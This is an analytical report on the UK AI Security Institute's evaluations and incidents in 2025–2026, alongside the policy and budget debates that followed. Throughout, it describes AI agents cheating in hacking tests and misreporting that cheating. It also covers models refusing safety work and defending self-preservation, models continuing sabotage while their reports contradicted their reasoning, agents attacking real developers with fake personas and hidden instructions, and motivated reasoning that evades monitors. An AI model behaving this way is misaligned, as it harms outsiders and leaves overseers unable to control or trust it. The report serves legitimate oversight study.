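The *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes some evidence on both what models can do and what they tend to do. On a set of simplified tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself across the internet, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones. To check for sandbagging, the institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for reasoning in which a model planned to do badly on purpose. It found none, although in a few cases a model noticed it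 was being tested and acted differently.

The institute's more elaborate alignment evaluations test for sabotage. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (November 2025) examines whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. AI companies already use models for research, and a model could, for example, put a subtle fault in a tool meant to monitor its successors. If nobody noticed the fault, a badly aligned model could make later ones more dangerous.

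*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. The scenarios are set inside Anthropic, but everything in them is simulated. A second AI model plays the user and makes up the computer system's responses, and it can go back and try another approach if the conversation is unproductive. In one type of scenario, the model under test has to help make an AI system less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model worked alone, and whether the system to be changed was the model itself.

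The institute tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 for sabotage. A grading model flagged a few records as sabotage. The researchers read some of these and judged each one a false alarm, usually because the model had a reasonable explanation for not doing the task in the best way. They therefore reported no sabotage by any model. They did not report the total number of runs, so readers can't work out how rare sabotage would have to be for the test to miss it.

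The researchers did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help. In some cases, the models objected that a system should not take part in its own training without human approval, a caution many developers would welcome. In others, they defended self-preservation as sometimes legitimate, which is more worrying in a model that is supposed to help make AI safer. Refusal is less dangerous than sabotage because people can see it and do the work another way. Outside the test, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help the researchers format text for this study because the research involved deception.

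#### Models that recognise a test

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In one of two measurements of this awareness, Souly and colleagues counted how often models raised the possibility of a test unprompted. When the models could reason before answering, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its private reasoning, so this is weak evidence that it did not suspect a test.

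They also asked models directly to tell test records from records of real use. When the simulation contained ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, not much better than guessing. The models could usually identify the sabotage scenarios as tests because the subject matter was high-stakes, even though the simulated computer was convincing.

The researchers argued that the results could still be useful despite this, because a model given the same delicate task in real work at a company would presumably also suspect a test and behave the same way. But this argument depends on such tasks remaining unusual. A model that did safety research every day would have less reason to suspect a test, so its behaviour in the simulation would be a poorer guide to its behaviour at work.

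#### The study of April 2026

UK AISI extended the method in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It tested four Anthropic models: Mythos Preview, an early version of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In each of 297 scenarios, the model worked on a whole task without human help. Again, none of the models committed sabotage unprompted, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help.

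The institute's summary gives the number of scenarios but not the total number of runs. If the institute ran each of the 297 scenarios once and found no sabotage, the true rate in such scenarios would probably be below about 1% (3 ÷ 297, a common rule of thumb). More runs without sabotage would lower that limit, but they would not rule out that a model behaves well because it recognises the test. All four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when the institute asked them to.

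The institute also added a test that starts in the middle of a task. The model receives a record of earlier work, apparently its own, in which it has already begun to sabotage the research, and it can then correct the damage or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview carried on, its account of the work contradicted its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

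In practice, a model seldom takes over a task in which sabotage has already begun, although UK AISI noted that this could happen where several models share a task. It also isn't clear whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it. The result is still a reason for concern, because Mythos Preview was also the best attacker the institute had tested on The Last Ones, and a small tendency to deceive matters more in a model that could do a lot of damage.

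These evaluations leave large gaps. They cover one kind of misalignment in one kind of workplace, and nearly all the models came from Anthropic, which gave the institute access to the models' private reasoning. They also did not cover the behaviour that later caused the most trouble. In July 2026, agents in one of the institute's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations without permission, and GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations that the institute published in September.

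### Cheating in the hacking tests

By July 2026 the institute had found misbehaviour during its hacking tests in every model it checked. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges with set rules. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses "cheating" to mean breaking those rules, or going outside the scope of the task, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Some models searched the internet for the answer. Others attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the test software for the solution.

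The five models tested were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop. Nobody had told them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives 475 test runs per model, so GPT-5.4 would have tried to cheat in about 67 of them. The true rates may be higher, because the institute found the attempts with an AI monitor that it expected to miss some.

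In the most striking case, the institute had set up a test wrongly, so that no model could solve it. The model kept trying, and wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but the institute thought it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Cheating by AI models matters for both risks because it is a form of misalignment and also distorts tests for misuse. The institute reads the records of its published capability tests by hand to check that cheating hasn't inflated the scores. It believes it hasn't missed any, but it can't be certain.

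Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check. Their answers did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may have been honest misunderstanding of the rules. More capable models did not cheat more often, which the institute took as a sign that training methods matter more than raw ability. If so, better training could reduce cheating, but developers have known about the problem for more than a year and have not solved it.

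The contrast with the sabotage studies probably comes from what training has encouraged the models to do. A model that cheats is still pursuing the goal it was given, but by forbidden means. To sabotage safety research, it would need some reason to work against its goal. The cheating results suggest that excessive persistence is a more common problem than disloyalty in current models, though they don't rule out disloyalty.

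### Counting the blog posts

UK AISI published 72 posts on its blog between 14 February 2025, when it took its present name, and 26 October 2026. As a rough measure of how its public work divides between the two risks, the posts can be sorted by main subject, judging from each title and one-line summary:

- *Misuse* covers harm that people do with AI, the chemical and biological abilities that could help them, and safeguards or defences against them.
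- *Alignment and control* covers models that act against instructions, the skills they would need to escape control, and ways of aligning or supervising them.
- *Both* covers tests of how well models hack by themselves, cheating and sandbagging, and posts that announce work on both risks.
- *Other* covers general methods and tools, partnerships, effects on society and general overviews.

| Group | Posts | Share | Examples |
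|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 12 | 17% | Jailbreaks, fraud, the two biology studies |
| Alignment and control | 16 | 22% | The sabotage studies, the incident of July 2026 |
| Both | 10 | 14% | The Last Ones, the lag of open-weight models, cheating |
| Other | 34 | 47% | Statistical tools, persuasion, agreements with companies |

Alignment and control have four more posts than misuse, but this lead depends on how posts are classified. Seven of the ten posts under "both" are hacking tests. The institute's 2025 agenda called this area "cyber misuse", and following that label would give 19 posts on misuse and 16 on alignment and control. Some other posts could also be reclassified. For example, a post on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, is under "other" as an effect on people, but it could count as misalignment.

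The subjects of the institute's posts changed over time. All seven posts on hacking tests date from 2026, as do ten of the 16 on alignment and control. Only five of the 12 posts on misuse are from that year.

These figures don't measure effort. Only two of the 72 posts are mainly about chemistry or biology, and the institute published both on the same day in October 2026. Yet it has a team for the subject, which had been testing models for years. In a job advertisement, *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, the institute told applicants that the team shares its findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments. Applicants must pass Developed Vetting, a high level of security clearance that the institute does not require for every job. When the institute released the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it acknowledged that it had until then shared its results mainly within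 government and with AI companies.

Posts also represent very different amounts of work. The announcement of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, counts as one post under "other", and so does a notice about an agreement with Microsoft. The institute wrote several posts only because of the July incident and its aftermath. Measuring effort fairly would require figures for each team's staff time and computing power, which the institute doesn't publish.

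## Agents that acted without instruction in 2026, and how the institutes responded

In July 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's hacking tests attacked people and organisations outside the test, although nobody had told them to. The institute was running the test to find out what an attacker could do with the models, but it also obtained some of the best public evidence of misalignment. Over the next three months, it studied why the agents did this. In October, the American centre and two security agencies published guidance for AI companies on such incidents, although the centre's mandate doesn't mention misalignment.

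### The incident of July 2026

To compare a new simulated network with an older one, the institute told agents based on seven models to find a protected piece of data, and ran the test 122 times. The agents had internet access, as a human attacker would, and the institute had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. It had long tested models this way.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July. They found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real program on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together. The institute stopped every run within an hour. When it reviewed the records, it found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations since 25 July.

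Claude Mythos 5 took most of the actions. It is a later Anthropic model than Mythos Preview, which the institute had tested in the spring. Constantin reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) that Mythos 5 went outside the test in nine of its 43 runs. The figures for the five other models in the table were calculated.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
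|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The rate of nine runs in 43, about one in five, is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task and explaining how to use the accounts it had created. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a single long sequence.

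In that sequence, Mythos 5 had failed to find the data by the permitted means. It wrongly inferred that a machine in the test downloaded software from a GitHub project, and it tried to hide malicious code in that project. This is a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The project's developers had no connection with the test.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. The agent replied that the code was harmless and created a second identity to support its claim. Demir told Reuters that he had thought the agent was human because it was "clearly lying" to him (NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*). He didn't back down, and the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected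 the code.

Agents also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, to real people, and left hidden instructions where other AI coding tools might follow them. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that alert people, rather than technical barriers, had stopped them. According to Scientific American, the institute wrote in its report that the sequence was the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions.

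 Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agent had "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception".

### The test or the model?

The design of the test was partly to blame. In some runs, an error in the instructions prohibited the intended solution, so an agent had little chance of succeeding within the rules. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't cover how the agents were allowed to use the internet. The institute hadn't thought it clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

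This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went outside the test even when they had everything they needed to solve it as intended. The institute's main explanation was persistence, meaning that the agent kept looking for ways to finish its task, and some of the ways it found involved deceiving people. The cheating that the institute had reported a week before the incident fits the same description, except that the shortcut in the incident involved strangers.

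In August the institute said the evidence was mixed on whether Mythos 5 knew that its target was real. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes some of the model's private reasoning. Mythos 5 at first rejected one method because causing real harm was "completely off the table". It then went back and forth on whether it was in a simulation. Eventually it wrote that "the consequences are genuine", and continued the attack.

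The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes a study of this question that the institute published in October. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had supposedly done so far, like the notes an agent uses to continue a long task. They then either let it carry on or asked whether carrying on would be harmful. In some versions, they added that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not make the model attack less often. When asked, it would agree that the attack was harmful but still carry it out.

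Mythos 5 often reasoned, against the evidence, that the target was simulated. The institute found no cases where bad reasoning led the model to conclude that a target was real. Because honest confusion should produce both kinds of mistake, the institute described the pattern as *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning biased towards whatever conclusion lets the model continue. Mythos 5 did this more than Anthropic's less capable models, and the institute found similar inconsistencies in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

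The follow-up study is less conclusive because the researchers presumably didn't put a real person at risk again, so a model that suspected a simulation would have been right, whatever was written in the notes. That can't excuse the original attack. The institute also cautioned that a model's written reasoning isn't enough to establish what caused its behaviour, and that the results might not apply outside hacking tests.

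Anthropic's separate analysis is better evidence that the fault lay in the model as well as the test. The company restarted the July task from one point in the record and let different models continue. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026). If the flawed instructions had been enough to cause the attack, the other models should have attacked about as often.

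The 83% should not be expected in ordinary use, because every replay began at a point chosen from a run that had already gone wrong. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its newer models behave better. But the company called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", which it had little reason to say if it could plausibly have blamed the test. Not all of its results for newer models are reassuring. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports another set of simulations, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model.

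Motivated reasoning also matters for control research, because some monitors judge an agent partly by its reasoning. An agent that has convinced itself its target is simulated will look less dangerous to these monitors than it is. Anthropic acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the problem for this reason, but said its internal systems as a whole would have caught the behaviour immediately.

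### The simulations with GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI used what it had learned to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and published the results on 28 September. This time the internet, the software projects and their developers were simulated, so an agent could attack outsiders without affecting real ones.

GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

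The test conditions made an attack more likely than in ordinary use. The institute had again switched off the filters meant to block hacking. It also gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts (Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*), so the model started from a position much like the one Mythos 5 had reached in July. The 29.2% is therefore an estimate of how often Astra attacks when it is stuck, the filters are off and it has a tempting way around the problem.

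The wording of the instructions also affected how often Astra completed attacks. When the institute stated that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still did so, but only occasionally. Help Net Security's headline fits those runs better than the ones behind the 29.2% figure.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who got such a vague answer might also feel free to go ahead, though probably not with a fraud against strangers. Some of the attacks may therefore be due as much to the reply as to the model. The attacks under the stricter instructions are harder to explain this way.

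According to the institute, the main limitation was that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. As in the sabotage studies, the model may have been more careful because it suspected a test, but it may also have attacked more freely because it believed nobody could get hurt.

Comparing the three models is more informative than any single percentage, but it doesn't separate their willingness to attack from their ability. Completing a supply-chain attack requires both, and Astra is a better hacker than its predecessors, so some of the increase could come from skill alone. But Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate, which suggests that skill is not the full explanation. In July the institute had found that more capable models did not cheat more often, so its evidence on whether misbehaviour grows with capability is mixed.

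### What a misuse test revealed about misalignment

The July test used a hard target and a capable model without filters, as a test for misuse needs to. These conditions also gave the agents an opportunity and a reason to exceed their instructions. Their harmful actions served the task, unlike the sabotage that the institute's alignment evaluations had tested for.

The institute concluded in its August report that harm could come both from people who deliberately misuse public models and from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a research organisation. The second danger exists before a model is on sale, when customers cannot yet misuse it.

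The incident is a reason for institutes not to separate their misuse and alignment staff too strictly. A team that only measured hacking ability could have recorded these runs as failures to find the data. General security monitoring raised the alarm, but it was not aimed at misalignment, and the institute needed alignment evaluation methods to find out what had happened. But a team that only studied misalignment might never have given a model such a difficult target with the filters off.

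Misalignment also made testing for misuse harder. The institute announced tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of its tests and more checks that each task has a permitted solution. It also planned to audit its past tests and arrange an independent review with METR. Obsolete praised its 35-page technical report but asked why the institute had run such a test without better monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The institute conceded it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved.

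The institute then decided to run future evaluations offline, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. Offline tests protect outsiders, but they may underestimate what a real attacker with internet access could do. This limitation was not obvious in a later test called Zero Energy, which simulated a company network with stronger defences than the earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 23 runs that finished, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. But another setup mistake had started the models further inside the network than the institute intended.

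Developers also became more cautious. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it was analysing the British incident and three break-ins by Claude models during other tests. It paused some outside cyber tests, and eWeek reported that it withheld its latest Claude model from the British institute's pre-release testing. If the July incident contributed to that decision, the institute lost a chance to test a model for misuse because a different model had misbehaved.

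### The American definition of a control incident

By October the American government was also under pressure to respond. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in September Australia's prime minister confirmed that one of them had entered the country's Medicare statistics portal. The American centre, by then called CAISSI, wrote its guidance with the National Security Agency's Super Intelligence Security Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure.

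NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. That would include UK AISI as well as the big developers. The agencies wrote that it might also apply to organisations that use such agents.

The guidance introduces the term *SI control incident*, where SI stands for super intelligence, the government's new name for AI. An event qualifies if it meets three conditions:

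- an agent takes significant actions;
- neither its operator nor an attacker directed it to take them;
- the actions breach rules or protections that the operator set up to limit the task or keep people in control.

The rules can be implicit, and the event doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation. An incident that was foreseeable or imminent but didn't happen counts as a near-miss.

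The July incident meets all three conditions. The institute had not told its agents to leave strangers alone, but no reasonable reading of the task included deceiving them. The error in the instructions doesn't exempt the incident, because the agencies' own examples include agents that exploit a misconfiguration caused by human error.

The agencies don't count actions directed by an attacker as control incidents. If an agent acts because of a prompt injection or a planted backdoor, they treat its actions as instructed. They contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent can cause both at once by breaking into another organisation's network without instruction.

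The exclusion makes practical sense. After a hidden instruction, investigators need to find the attacker and block the route they used. If nobody gave an instruction, investigators have to examine the agent, its task and its limits instead. This distinction is similar to the one between misuse and misalignment, and it groups hidden instructions with misuse, as the British institute did when it assigned them to its safeguards team.

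Some of the British cases are hard to classify. In July, agents followed instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub. These came from neither the operator nor an attacker in the usual sense, so the later agents' actions probably count as uninstructed. Astra's simulated attacks are less clear, because an automatic reply had told it to use its judgement, and a company could argue that this gave its agent permission. Investigators may also not know at first whether an attacker was involved. Demir, for example, was sure that he had caught a human attacker.

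The definition covers much more than the American centre's mandate, which gives only cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks. An agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery without permission can cause a control incident. The centre could write about this under its existing mandate, which also requires it to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems. That clause concerns advice, however, and the guidance does not commit the centre to testing whether models tend to exceed their instructions. The mandate's clause on testing still refers to capabilities.

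### Incident response and alignment research

Incident response is closer to control than to alignment. It assumes that agents will sometimes do things nobody intended, and aims to prevent damage, notice problems quickly and limit their effects. A company could follow the guidance well and still have a model that regularly tries to exceed its instructions, as long as it stopped the model each time. Alignment research would try to find out why the model does this and train one that doesn't.

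The guidance mostly adapts established security practice to AI agents, so it isn't control research either. Control research would, for example, measure how often a monitor misses a dangerous action, rather than just advise having a monitor.

Good incident records are still valuable to alignment researchers. The British institute used its July records to design an experiment on motivated reasoning, then tested another company's model in similar situations. It thought the method could work on a much larger scale. It also noted that the method's main weakness is that past incidents can't reveal kinds of misbehaviour that no earlier model has shown. The institute called finding those "an urgent and open technical question".

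Much therefore depends on how much companies disclose. The British institute published a detailed account within about a week, while Obsolete described OpenAI's report on Hugging Face as meant as much to advertise its models' abilities as to inform the public. Under voluntary guidance, a company can publish as little as OpenAI did, or less.

The guidance can also be criticised for overlooking victims. It defines a control incident by whether an agent broke its operator's rules, not by whether it hurt anyone. If an operator allowed its agent to contact strangers and the agent misled them without breaking any rule, the strangers would have been wronged, but there might be no control incident. The guidance is written for organisations that run agents, and it gives people like Demir no right to an explanation or compensation.

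The agencies did consider outsiders, though the criticism could be read as saying they didn't. One of their ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and they advise companies to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. They also suggest judging an incident's severity partly by its effects on other people's systems. But a reporting channel is useful only to someone who knows which organisation to contact. Demir didn't know he was dealing with an AI agent, let alone one that belonged to the British government, until the institute told him.

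## Britain's budget and warnings of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 the British government put most of its new AI security money into defences against biological and cyber attack, while Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, warned mainly that people could lose control of AI. The £415 million announced in October included £120 million for UK AISI, which works on both risks, but no separate sum for alignment. Five weeks later the institute told Burnham there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

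### The October package

The government announced the package on 24 October, four days before the annual Budget. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used web programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes a government statement that Britain would benefit economically from AI only if it could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also named cyber attacks and biological risks. "Emerging AI-enabled threats" could include misaligned agents, but neither quotation mentions loss of control.

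Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, listed the items. The shares are arithmetic.

| Item | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, for testing and research | 120 | 29% |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | 24% |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | 65 | 16% |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will look for security flaws in infrastructure and the wider economy | 70 | 17% |
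| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for cyber defence | 60 | 14% |
| Total | 415 | 100% |

Biology receives £165 million, or 40% of the total, and cyber defence receives £130 million, or 31%. Threats usually counted as misuse therefore account for 71%. The other 29% goes to the institute in general, with nothing earmarked for alignment.

The institute could spend some of its £120 million on alignment research, but nothing in the coverage suggests that the government reserved any of it for that. Even if the institute spent all of it on alignment and control, the package would still include more money for biology.

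Eastern Eye and The Straits Times give no period for any of the sums, so the institute's increase is hard to judge. If its existing £66 million a year continues, an extra £120 million in a single year would almost triple its budget. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, a rise of 61%.

The 71% is only a rough guide to how the government ranks the dangers. Better cyber defences protect a hospital from criminals, but also from AI agents that attack without instruction, as agents did in the institute's test in July. Disease surveillance also detects natural outbreaks. Laboratories and medicines probably cost more than theoretical research, so a government equally worried about both risks would not spend equally on them.

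OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models in the biosecurity work. Google DeepMind and the life sciences company Basecamp Research will contribute expertise. At face value, the credits could be worth more than the £165 million of public money for biology, though they presumably cost the companies less than face value. They give the government another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models its institute tests.

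The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, said the Budget had put "another £500 million" behind testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is £85 million more than the October items add up to, and the description leaves out biology. If the £500 million excludes biology, the October items account for only £250 million of it, and the other half must be for something else, perhaps the schools, hospitals and councils. The biology money would then come on top, for a total of £665 million, and the institute's share would fall to 18%.

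### What the institute told the prime minister

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's directors, set out their concerns in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026. The government published it the next day.

The letter is about AI companies using their own models to build the next ones. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains that AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects also propose ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If better models do more of the research, it may produce better models sooner, and those models can do still more of it. Full automation of this loop is often called *recursive self-improvement*. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent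 months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Inc. Russia, a business magazine, described the evidence in detail, some of which may come from the primer. In August 2026 Claude models did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed nearly six eight-hour days of agents' work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded a case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

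The institute considers even partial automation dangerous, and the OpenAI figures help explain why. If checking work takes a quarter as long as doing it, a researcher would need one hour to check half a day of agents' work, but 12 hours to check six days' worth. The company would then have to leave some of the work unchecked or let other models check it, and any missed mistakes could affect the next generation of models.

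Outsiders may also learn about these models late. Inc. Russia reported that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before release and may never release some of them.

Faster progress would make both risks worse. AISI wrote in its primer that abilities useful for cyber attacks or biological misuse could arrive sooner, and that progress could outpace the work of measuring those abilities and testing safeguards. But the directors' main conclusion was that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they added that they "remain highly uncertain".

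They had good reasons for this caution. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, and so could the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the evidence also comes from internal estimates by AI developers, who have an interest in making their progress look fast to investors.

The directors were more definite about the state of safety research. They wrote that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they would work on much more capable systems. HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a summary of a German news report, adds that the directors know of no method that fully ensures models act as their developers intend.

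In May 2025, UK AISI's alignment team had already assumed much the same about systems beyond AGI, and a year later the institute published a report on how oversight of AI systems could get worse. The institute now saw the matter as more urgent because it thought progress could speed up considerably as early as 2027.

### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham presented the warning on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other House of Commons committees. He called for international agreement on four guardrails:

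- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The first guardrail on the list describes alignment and control in plain words. Openness and independent checks would help with both risks, and misuse appears only in the closing phrase about bad actors. Peter Kyle had put misuse first when he explained the institute's new name to Parliament in February 2025.

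Burnham's practical measures had the opposite emphasis. The week before, a cyber attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an investigation and a review of every government department's cyber defences. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as hospitals and energy companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On control, he only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The new legal duties in his statement therefore fall mostly on the likely victims of an attack rather than on AI developers.

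Burnham also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Its job is both to pursue the benefits of AI and to manage it safely.

Burnham's most ambitious plan is a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit isn't until November of that year, and he acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long. If AI progress does speed up in 2027, the agreement could come too late to influence the first stage of that speedup.

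### The institute's standards

The Prime Minister's Office planned to have the institute publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Inc. Russia reported that the drafts would be voluntary. They would cover monitoring of advanced models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. Developers currently decide how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits.

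The institute had begun similar work before the letter. On 12 October UK AISI published a post, "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development", on the challenges facing the leading developers, the practices they need most urgently, and how the institute will work with industry on them. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) described the post as technical guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models. So the standards probably grew out of the institute's existing plans, and Burnham put them to diplomatic use.

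The standards lean towards control. A company that monitors the agents doing its research is mainly guarding against agents that exceed their instructions, although monitoring can also catch customers who misuse a model. The institute has relevant experience from trying to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally, and it published early lessons from that work in July.

Press accounts of the letter don't mention a request for more alignment funding or for legal powers over developers. The directors may have considered such requests a matter for ministers.

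### Doubts about the warning

Some people already thought the fear of recursive self-improvement had gone too far. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity before the letter came out, discusses METR's study of Anthropic. METR found that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

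Sceptics, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said the study lacked rigour, partly because Anthropic had removed a lot of data from the public version. They also said Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' capabilities. If that spending explained most of the improvement, the feedback loop would be weaker than it looked, and progress would slow once the company could no longer increase its spending so quickly. However, AI research assistance and extra computing power could both have contributed.

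The essay agreed that companies should not hand AI development over to AI, and supported laws to prevent it. But it warned that fear could lead governments to treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, or to ban progress in fields such as biomedicine. Burnham's guardrails don't go that far. They require that people be able to step in, but they don't require companies to stop automating research.

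Other critics wanted the government to do more. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, had asked the AI minister in a September letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

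Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He responded to Burnham's warning by predicting a very large number of hacking incidents in 2027, in a BBC interview reported by Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca*. He seems to consider loss of control the greater danger but to expect cyber attacks to cause trouble first.

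### The dispute over access

The institute can't check any standard properly unless developers let it examine their models, and in September it became doubtful whether they all would. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the report in Parliament on 9 September. In the reply LBC quoted, Burnham spoke generally about AI and national security and did not say whether the report was true.

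AISI had moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, whose spokesperson replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Astra is an OpenAI model, so that test didn't settle whether Anthropic had withheld its own model.

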